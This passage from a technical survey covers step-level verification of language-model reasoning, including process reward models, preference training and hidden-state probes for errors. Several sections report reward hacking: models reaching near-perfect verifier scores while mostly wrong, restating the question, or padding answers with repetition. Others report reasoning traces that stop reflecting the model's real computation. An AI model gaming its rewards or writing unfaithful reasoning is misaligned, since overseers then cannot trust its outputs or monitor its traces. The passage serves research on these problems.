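A scoring verifier reads a prefix and outputs a number rₜ between 0 and 1 for the latest step. To build one, Zhang and colleagues took a language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a single number at the end of each step. With hard labels, the usual training loss is *cross-entropy*. If yₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one,

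lossₜ = −yₜ log rₜ − (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ).

Step 3 of the running example is false, so y₃ = 0. A score of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.22, and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. For soft labels, the researchers used the squared error (rₜ − yₜ)² instead.

Zheng and colleagues' survey of process reward models describes a loss for contrast pairs. If the verifier gives raw scores f⁺ to the correct step and f⁻ to the incorrect one, the loss is −log σ(f⁺ − f⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This trains the verifier to score the correct step higher. The scores have no fixed meaning on their own, so researchers still have to choose a threshold if they want labels.

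Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number, usually by multiplying them, taking the lowest, or taking the last. The table shows this for the running example, with invented scores from two verifiers, one that scores validity and one that estimates continuation value.

| What the scores estimate | Steps 1 to 4 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
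| Continuation value | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 1 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. The product falls quickly with length, since 50 steps at 0.98 each give 0.36. Using the minimum score instead avoids this problem. Using the last score is a poor choice here because it doesn't account for the false step 3.

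For verifiers trained on rollout labels, the last score works best (see the section on sampled continuations). Each score estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times, and taking the minimum uses an estimate that later steps have made outdated. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, using the last score departs from the original purpose of a process reward model.

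### Verifiers that reason before they label

Other verifiers write out an analysis and then label the steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the labels. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof that contains an error,

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

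For a proof without errors, the first term is 0.7 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise. A response scores 0 if its verdict contradicts its own step labels.

In their worked example, the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0.5, and it correctly judges the proof to be flawed, so it receives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The table shows other responses to the same proof.

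| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A verifier that gives every step the same label cannot do well, because the reward multiplies the two shares. If the reward were just the share of correct labels, a verifier that accepted every step would earn 0.67 on this proof.

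The formula also penalizes some mistakes less than others. Flagging one step too early carries a penalty of 0.175 here, while flagging one step too late carries a penalty of 0.35, because the proof has more correct steps than incorrect ones. When errors come late in a proof, an early flag is the safer guess. This might have contributed to these verifiers' early flags on ProcessBench, although no one has tested that.

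For each proof, the researchers sampled eight responses and used Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method described in the first section. Each response's advantage applies to all its tokens, including the analysis, but the reward doesn't depend on the content of the analysis. A verifier that flags the right steps for a bad reason therefore receives the full reward. Outcome rewards have the same weakness when used to train a model to solve problems. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues addressed this weakness by having a second model check the reported flaws.

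### Preference training on pairs of steps

Step labels can also train the model that writes the solutions. One method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that ordinary DPO compares whole solutions, which works less well for long chains of reasoning. A rejected solution may contain many good steps before its first mistake, and DPO can make those less likely too.

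Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares only the next step after a correct prefix. If p is the prefix, s⁺ the correct step and s⁻ the incorrect one, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(s⁺ | p) / π₀(s⁺ | p)) − log(π(s⁻ | p) / π₀(s⁻ | p))]).

π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a fixed copy from before training, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. In the running example, p contains the problem and the two correct sums, s⁺ is the statement that 15 appears twice and the total is 98, and s⁻ is the statement that no number appears twice and the total is 113. Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of s⁺ and halves that of s⁻, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1. Steps 1 and 2 are the same for both continuations, so the loss doesn't penalize them.

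What the model learns depends on where the labels come from. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Step-DPO uses stronger language models to judge the steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a version that uses a verifier trained on sampled continuations. This teaches the model to prefer steps that lead to right answers, even if some of those steps are false.

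Preference training is simpler than reinforcement learning, but *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes two limits. The model learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it can't discover better steps by trying new ones. Training also tends to lower the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two.

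### Rewarding progress or validity

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new solutions and receives rewards for them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple way to reward validity, which is to use log q, where q is the verifier's probability that the step is correct. A step with q = 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with q = 0.1 gets −2.30.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for a different target. They think step rewards should help the model find right answers, and that it may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps along the way. They therefore reward *progress*, the change in continuation value that a step brings about:

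progressₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁.

The table compares this with validity, using invented continuation values.

| Step | Valid? | Continuation value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have counted no number twice", total 113 | no | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.3 |
| The correction to 98 | yes | 0.5 → 1 | +0.5 |
| "15 is odd", after step 2 | yes | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0 |
| Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | no | 0.7 → 1 | +0.3 |

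In the running example, progress correctly penalizes the false step, even though the model often recovers from it, and rewards the correction. But progress also rewards the invalid cancellation, because the cancellation gives the right number.

Progress can also guide a search better than continuation value alone. In one of their examples, the search must choose between a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix and one that raises it by 0.20 from a less promising prefix. Ranking by continuation value keeps the first step because the chance of success after it is still higher.

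The continuation values for measuring progress should come from a different model than the one in training. Setlur and colleagues call this model the *prover*. If the model in training is its own prover, the step rewards lead to the same updates as outcome rewards. A very weak prover fails after nearly every step and a very strong one succeeds after nearly every step, so neither one's values separate good steps from bad.

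If each attempt succeeds with probability v, a prover that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one, if there is one, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)ᴷ. When a step raises v from 0.2 to 0.4, the success rate with K = 4 rises from 0.59 to 0.87, which is more than the 0.2 increase in v. With K = 32, both rates are over 0.99, so the progress almost disappears. In the researchers' search experiments, K = 4 usually worked best.

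"Rewarding Progress" trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems, adding progress rewards to the outcome reward. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The smaller model was the best prover for both model sizes. These are good results for small models from 2024, but they don't show that progress rewards would help a model that already solves most of its training problems.

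In a related experiment, researchers rewarded steps by their continuation value under a strong prover, and the model learned to restate the question without ever solving it. Restatements scored highly because the prover could still solve the problem after them. Measuring progress removes that bonus, because restating the question doesn't change the prover's chance of success.

Progress rewards are closely related to Step-DPO. *GPO* (2025) covers pairs of steps that share a prefix, where the preferred step is the one with more progress. It proves that preference training on these pairs has the same optimum as training on the model's own steps with each step weighted by exp(progress / β). With β = 0.5, the correction in the table would have a weight of 2.7 and the false step 3 a weight of 0.55.

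Rewarding progress is better when researchers know the final answers and only want the model to get more of them right. Progress can't be used to score the steps of a written proof, because a proof has no final answer to check. Rewarding validity works for proofs, and it is also better when the reasoning itself has to be sound, provided that the labels are reliable.

### Rewarding single Lean tactics

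Formal proofs don't need a learned verifier. Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, using Lean to check every tactic. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1.

They subtract the group's average success rate from each score and add the result to the ordinary outcome advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. That token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines the next proof step. Applying the score to every token worked less well.

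Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the average is 0.25. Every token in a failed proof then has an outcome advantage of −0.58. The first token of each tactic receives a further −0.30 if the tactic is sound and −0.35 if it fails. A sound tactic in a failed proof is therefore penalized almost as much as a failing one.

The table shows the share of theorems that each prover proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

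| Further training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome rewards | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactic rewards | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Combining tactic and outcome rewards was never worse than using outcome rewards alone, but the gains were small. The largest, 1.3 points on MiniF2F, amounts to about three of its 244 problems. Tactic rewards alone did worse than outcome rewards for STP-Lean, probably because they do little to reward finishing a proof.

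It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the step labels. When Kim and Yun gave all tactics in failed proofs the same score, STP-Lean's results on MiniF2F were 0.6 points higher with 32 attempts and 0.5 points lower with 64. On ProofNet they were about one point lower with either number of attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving extra weight to the first token of each tactic, whatever its label.

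### The objection in the DeepSeek-R1 report

The best-known case against step rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on an influential open reasoning model. It makes three objections:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means that the model finds ways to score highly without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training.

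DeepSeek instead rewarded right answers and the required format. Training with these rewards alone raised an early version of the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek acknowledges that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, and that its own failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work.

The first two objections have weakened where a program can define and check the steps. A Lean tactic has a clear beginning and end, and Lean can label it with little extra work. For ordinary prose, researchers still disagree about where to divide a trace into steps, and LeanPRM's audit suggests that many of its "incorrect" labels are wrong. Both objections are still strong outside mathematics.

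There is also good evidence for the third objection. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models only on the scores of open process reward models and obtained rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The trained models were small and the problems were hard, so the low accuracy is unsurprising, but the near-perfect rewards were plainly wrong.

However, "inevitably" seems too strong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, designed a step reward that held up better. Their verifier estimates hₜ, the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step t, given that it was on track before. The probability that the whole solution stays on track is

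S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − hₜ). The step rewards therefore add up to log S. If h is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6 for three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.92, and S is 0.34.

The reward has the same form as the textbook's log q, but the researchers train the verifier so that S matches the final outcome. No step can earn more than zero, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps. This may help explain why the method resisted a failure the researchers saw with two older kinds of step reward, in which the model's answers filled up with repetition and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

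They trained a 7-billion-parameter model without checking its answers. The table compares the new reward with an ordinary process reward model and with PURE, an earlier method that judges a solution by its worst step.

| Step reward | MATH | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| PURE | 76.0% | 36.7% | 26.6% | 70.0% |
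| Conditional reward | 77.8% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 67.5% |

The large AIME difference may be noise, since that test has only 30 problems. Adding answer checks to the new reward raised the MATH result to 80.4% but lowered the AIME 2024 result to 33.3%, which also suggests that the AIME figures are noisy. The researchers report that their step reward did about as well as answer checks alone. It can therefore replace known answers during this stage of training, but there is little evidence that it works better. A longer run with a stronger model might also reveal weaknesses that this one did not.

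"Going wrong" here means the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The training labels come from *Math-Shepherd*'s rollouts, and the loss treats every step as on track if the solution reaches the right answer. In the running example, this loss would train the verifier to accept step 3. The method avoids one kind of reward hacking but does not teach the verifier to recognize all false statements.

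Exact checkers answer the third objection better, because a model can't use persuasive wording to make Lean accept an invalid tactic. The PRoSFI method described earlier brings some of this protection to prose, but only for the claims in its structured records.

Using outcome rewards instead of step rewards may not prevent reward hacking. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that outcome rewards teach models to guess an answer and test it, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation and giving up gets none. The paper recommends penalizing bad reasoning during training, but presents its explanation for the guessing as a conjecture that still needs a controlled experiment.

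### Acceptable steps and actual reasoning

Step rewards depend on the text a model writes, so even when every rewarded step is correct, they may teach the model to write acceptable steps while it finds its answer in some other way. The trace would then look better, but readers would learn less from it about how the model works.

*Decodable but Not Faithful*, mentioned earlier for its altered Lean proofs, gives some support to this concern. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained models to write explanations that carry a checker's verdict, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. The explanations could carry the verdict without reflecting how the model had reached its answer. The failures that Tiwari and colleagues found are weaker evidence because the rewarded reasoning was itself bad. They show that models can learn to satisfy a verifier, but not that good steps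 stop reflecting the computation behind them.

On the other hand, step rewards can improve results. Setlur and colleagues and Zhang, Shan and colleagues both obtained higher accuracy on new problems, which would be surprising if the model had learned only to make its answers look better. Still, a model could become more accurate while its written reasoning becomes less faithful. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also found that phrases such as "let's check" became more common as accuracy rose. They interpret this as more self-reflection, but counting phrases can't show whether the model checked anything.

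The concern hardly matters for a formal proof if the goal is a correct theorem, because the tactics are the proof and Lean checks them the same way however the model found them. It matters much more when people read a trace to understand or monitor the model. Researchers could investigate it by running the forced-answer test from *Drop the Act* before and after training. If the model settled on its answer much earlier after training but its written reasoning stayed as long, the later steps would probably be contributing less to the answer.

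## Probing hidden states with step labels

Process reward models and judge models assess the text of a trace, while a probe uses hidden states, the numbers that the model computes as it processes that text. If a simple classifier can separate true steps from false ones using only the hidden states, they contain information about correctness. But the result depends heavily on the labels, and the same information may be available from the text or even from the length of the trace.

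### How to train a probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over each labelled trace.
2. Store its hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the step.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the stored numbers, without changing the model.
4. Test the classifier on problems that it did not see in training.

The traces should normally come from the model under study. PRM800K's solutions came from a version of GPT-4, so if Llama processes them, its hidden states reflect reading another model's mistakes rather than making its own. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* generated and labelled new traces for this reason.

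A common choice of classifier is the *logistic probe*. If h is the hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, the probe estimates

p(correct) = σ(w·h + b),

where w·h multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and σ is the function from the previous section, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss.

Another method needs no training beyond taking averages. If μ⁺ is the average hidden state for correct steps and μ⁻ the average for incorrect ones, the *difference-of-means direction* is

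d = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The classifier labels a step correct if d·h is greater than d·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2, the value halfway between the two averages.

The two methods can find different directions. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for correct steps and −1 for incorrect ones, plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The averages differ only in the first number, so d = (2, 0). But subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, so a logistic probe learns weights proportional to (1, −1). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) therefore uses averages, not probe weights, to find a direction for changing a model's behaviour.

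Early work on probing for truth used short statements instead of reasoning traces. Burns and colleagues used contrast pairs of true and false statements. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the finding that a probe can classify statements without ground-truth labels. Marks and Tegmark studied hidden states for collections of true and false statements, and Mehrafarin and Konstas credit them, among others, with the difference-of-means direction. Reasoning steps are harder to study because their correctness often depends on the text before them.

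Most of the studies below report the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if most of the steps it flags as errors are correct.

### Probes for intermediate answers

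Reasoning models often reach an answer, express doubt about it and try again. Zhang and colleagues tested whether hidden states show which of these intermediate answers are right. They studied six open models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They divided each trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged chunks until each contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared each answer with the known correct answer.

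The running example would have two chunks. Steps 1 to 3 end in 113, so their chunk is labelled incorrect, and step 4 ends in 98, so its chunk is labelled correct. Each label describes only the chunk's answer, so the two correct sums are in the chunk labelled incorrect.

The probe was a small neural network that took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk as input. In many cases, a linear probe did about as well. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic problems. In 21 of 24 tests, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.1 or less on average.

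This reliability did not always carry over to other problems. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K but 0.63 on the logic problems. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its probabilities were off by 0.28 on average.

Zhang and colleagues also report that hidden states predict whether an answer is correct before the model writes it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and peaked at 79%. But about 77% of the chunks contained a right answer, so a classifier that always guessed "right" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best. AUROC, which is better evidence here, rose as the answer approached, though the early predictions may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

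The probe was useful for stopping the model once it had found the answer. When the researchers ended each trace at the first answer to which the probe gave a probability above 0.85 of being correct, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about five points less accurate for a similar number of tokens.

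### Probes for single steps

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a judge model's labels for individual steps. They had Qwen3-8B write three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K. The judge was either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself, and it was given the correct final answer. The probe takes hidden states from every layer, passes them through one small transformer layer, averages over the tokens of the step and outputs a probability. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with 7 billion or more for the larger process reward models in the study.

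The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong steps. It is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over cutoffs that catch increasing shares of the errors. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common errors are, so the first row shows the result for random scores.

| Step scorer | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All eight test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
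| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| 7B reward model trained on PRM800K | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Probe, Qwen3-8B's own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

Although trained only on mathematics problems, the probes nearly matched the best reward models in mathematics and beat them in other subjects. DeepSeek-R1 also produced the test labels, which matched human labels on 95% of a PRM800K sample and about 90% of 1,000 other steps. A probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels might have gained an advantage by picking up patterns in how that model labels steps. But the probe trained on Qwen's labels did better, so this can't explain the whole result.

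Results were less consistent on long traces from models in thinking mode, where Ni and colleagues treated every sentence as a step. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe scored 0.447 overall and the best reward model scored 0.427. For Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.585 overall and the best reward model scored 0.613, and on GSM8K the probe scored 0.535 while the best reward model scored 0.930.

The overall score for Qwen3-8B also fell, by 0.124, when the researchers trained a simpler, linear probe on individual tokens. It fell by only 0.060 with a transformer probe trained on individual tokens, so both the simpler classifier and the token labels seem to have lowered the score. The token labels mark every word of a false step as wrong, so even "I have" in step 3 of the running example would count as an error.

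Ni and colleagues tested how much each token mattered by replacing its hidden state with an average and measuring the change in the probe's score. The last token had the most influence in about 40% of steps, which supports the common practice of probing at that position. The word "Wait" had the most influence in about 2.5% of steps, and in those cases the probe may succeed partly because of a cue visible in the text.

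But the probes captured information that the reward models missed. On MATH, a reward model scored 0.586 and a probe that used attention weights and output scores instead of hidden states scored 0.529, while combining them gave 0.613. The probes' main disadvantage is that each works only with the model it was built for, whereas a reward model can score text from any source.

### Errors in the computational graph

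*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* examines how parts of Llama 3.1 8B influence one another, as well as their values. The researchers replaced one component of each layer with a *transcoder*, which approximates that component's calculation using 131,072 features. Only 128 features can be active at once, which makes them easier to interpret. For each step, a program then drew an *attribution graph*, a network whose links show how strongly the input tokens and active features affect each other and the next token.

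A classifier used statistics about each graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. The labels for the arithmetic and Boolean expressions were those that a program and a judge model agreed on, while the labels for GSM8K came from the judge alone.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | Graph classifier (AUROC) | Best other method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
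| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The GSM8K labels are the least certain. On about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps, the judge agreed with people 84.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26. Two people agreed with each other 87.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Most disagreements were about steps after the first error, and the researchers then removed those steps from the data.

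Hidden states may still contain information about errors, despite the linear probe's poor results. The probe used the average hidden state over each step, and for Boolean expressions and GSM8K it worked best at layer 0, where the model has looked up each token but not yet processed its context. A probe at that layer can use little more than which words appear. Ni and colleagues used a larger probe on hidden states and got much better results.

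A classifier with an AUROC of 0.92 can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, the graph classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. Since only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, about 3% of the steps it flagged would be errors.

The researchers also computed each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the step in question. On arithmetic, this lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86, so the completed step added information. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.70 at both points, so the classifier there may have detected that an error was likely, perhaps because the problem was hard, rather than that one had occurred.

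The signs of error also varied between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 0.44, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance on each. The method can therefore learn several kinds of error, but there is little evidence that it found a general sign of false reasoning.

The graphs did help the researchers correct individual mistakes. In one case, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but after adding 5 and 9 to get 14, it wrongly multiplied 14 by 7. The graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These interventions show that single features can cause errors, but two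 successful cases are too few to tell how often the method would work.

### When a trace can no longer recover

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried to find the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each write 144,000 traces across nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems. For every wrong trace, they sampled continuations from the start and from about every second step, usually eight from each point.

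If Vₜ is the continuation value after step t, they define the best reachable value as

V*ₜ = the highest V at step t or any later step.

The invented example below shows why they include later steps. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations that succeed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

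No continuation succeeds after step 2, but some succeed after step 3, so the trace was still recoverable. Recovery is lost at step 4, the first step where V* is 0.1 or less. This gives three types of failure:

- In a *capability gap*, V* is already 0.1 or less at step 0.
- In a trace *lost partway*, which the paper calls a PIT, V* falls to 0.1 or less at a later step.
- In a *near miss*, V* stays above 0.1 to the end.

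At 8B parameters, about 53% of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were lost partway and 9% were near misses. A capability gap means only that almost no sampled continuation succeeded, so another method might still solve the problem.

The step where recovery is lost may not be the first false one, as with other labels from continuations. If the running example had ended at 113, it would be a near miss as long as continuations from step 3 often corrected the double counting. The steps in this study are also at least 400 tokens long, so even a perfect probe would only identify a passage.

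#### What the confidence probe missed

The main probe, the confidence probe, was trained to predict whether a trace's final answer was right. At the end of the trace, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. Subhnil and colleagues compared it with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked its work. This classifier scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

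Most of the probe's apparent success was therefore possible without hidden states. The same could also be true in the other studies, since Zhang and colleagues' main results include no comparison with text features alone. The hidden states did add some information, as giving the text classifier the probe's score raised its AUROC by about 0.04.

The next table gives the share of wrong traces that the probe missed, meaning it put the chance of a right answer at 0.5 or higher.

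| Type of failure | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high rates partly reflect the cutoff. Only about a fifth of the traces were wrong, so a realistic probe gives most traces a high chance of being right. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The cutoff does not explain why the probe missed traces lost partway more often than near misses. After the researchers accounted for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start, this gap was still 12.5 percentage points at 8B, but only 3.7 points at 4B.

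Another probe used the same hidden states but ranked the two types in the opposite order. The confidence probe learned from final answers alone, while this one learned from the success rates of continuations whenever a trace was wrong. For the 8B model, the confidence probe scored a trace lost partway above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second probe did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not account for the whole reversal, but neither order can be read simply as what the model believes.

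The way the researchers split the data also affected the results. They first kept all traces of a problem on the same side of the split, then repeated the analysis with traces split at random, so that 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. At 4B, the random split barely changed the AUROC but more than doubled the gap between traces lost partway and near misses, from 3.7 to 8.5 points. A leak between training and test data can therefore distort a finding without making the overall score suspiciously high.

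#### A rule based on length

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the 4B model's completed traces to locate the step where recovery is lost. They compared the probe with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. For example, with a fraction of 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a trace with steps numbered 0 to 20. This rule is hard to beat because recovery tends to be lost late.

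On 2,289 traces from unseen problems, the probe came within two steps of the label 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes gave a small but reliable gain over the rule under one training setting and no clear gain under another. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates continuation values. It scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

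These results do not prove that the information is absent. The labels depend on 4 to 16 continuations at each tested step, so chance affects both the failure type and the location they record. Of the 815 traces labelled as lost partway using one set of continuations, 84 received a different failure type using another set. Nobody knows how well even a perfect probe could score against such labels.

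The study also stored hidden states from the wrong positions. The researchers meant to use the last token of each step, but a padding error in shorter traces moved the position earlier by up to 512 tokens. For about half the traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with corrected positions. They think noisy labels did more harm, but the position error could also have hidden a real signal.

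Results from a different classifier suggest that the model's internal activity may contain more information than the main probes found. The classifier used transcoder features from completed wrong traces to distinguish failures caused by capability gaps from those that went wrong partway through. On the 8B model it scored 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best method without internal data. Because it needs a completed trace, it cannot be used to stop a failing one early.

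### Labels from interventions

Researchers can label a hidden state by what happens when they copy it into another run (*activation patching*), rather than by whether the step is correct. Mehrafarin and Konstas prompted the model twice for each question, once for step-by-step reasoning and once for an immediate answer. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of the immediate-answer prompt with the hidden state from each token of the reasoning in turn, at the same layer. If the model then gave the right answer, they labelled the copied state *recovering*, and otherwise *failed*.

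They did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Logistic probes separated the two classes on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC on single tasks ranged from 0.52 to 0.93. Probes also transferred to other tasks, but less well. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

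These labels measure whether a state can help produce the right answer, regardless of the surrounding text. In step 3 of the running example, a state might lead to 98 when copied into the other run, even though the trace gives 113 at that point. That would suggest that the model already had the information it needed to correct itself, but the sentence in the trace would still be false. As with rollouts, a right answer to a yes-or-no question may be luck.

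Mehrafarin and Konstas then used each question's labels to change the model's behaviour. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the averages of its recovering and failed states, they turned the hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt to point along

c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Written reasoning reached 69% and used about ten times as many tokens. Qwen's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for written reasoning.

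However, this is not yet a better way to answer questions, because the method uses the known answer, which ordinary reasoning lacks, to determine which states count as recovering. When the researchers used one average direction for all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed close to that of the immediate-answer prompt, at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. A first attempt to predict each question's direction without its reasoning also failed. The results show that suitable directions exist for most questions, but not that a model can find them without the answer.

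### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that someone can extract the label from the hidden states. It does not show that the model uses the same information. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give an example where the two come apart. They trained a small model to reason in six hidden "latent thoughts" instead of written steps. The task was to combine three numbers:

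s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 and s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. A probe could read the intermediate value s₂ at all six latent thoughts.

To see where the model used this value, Liang and Pan changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and then copied in a hidden state from a correct run. Copying it at the marker before the latent thoughts could restore accuracy completely. Copying it at the first latent thought brought accuracy back to around 80%, and at the second to around 70% in the earlier layers. Copying it at any of the remaining four did not restore accuracy at all.

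A patch can fail because other positions still contain the wrong value, so the researchers also tested the model with the answer position drawing on only one latent thought at a time. Any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Neither test found that the model relied on the value in the last two, although the probe could still read it there.

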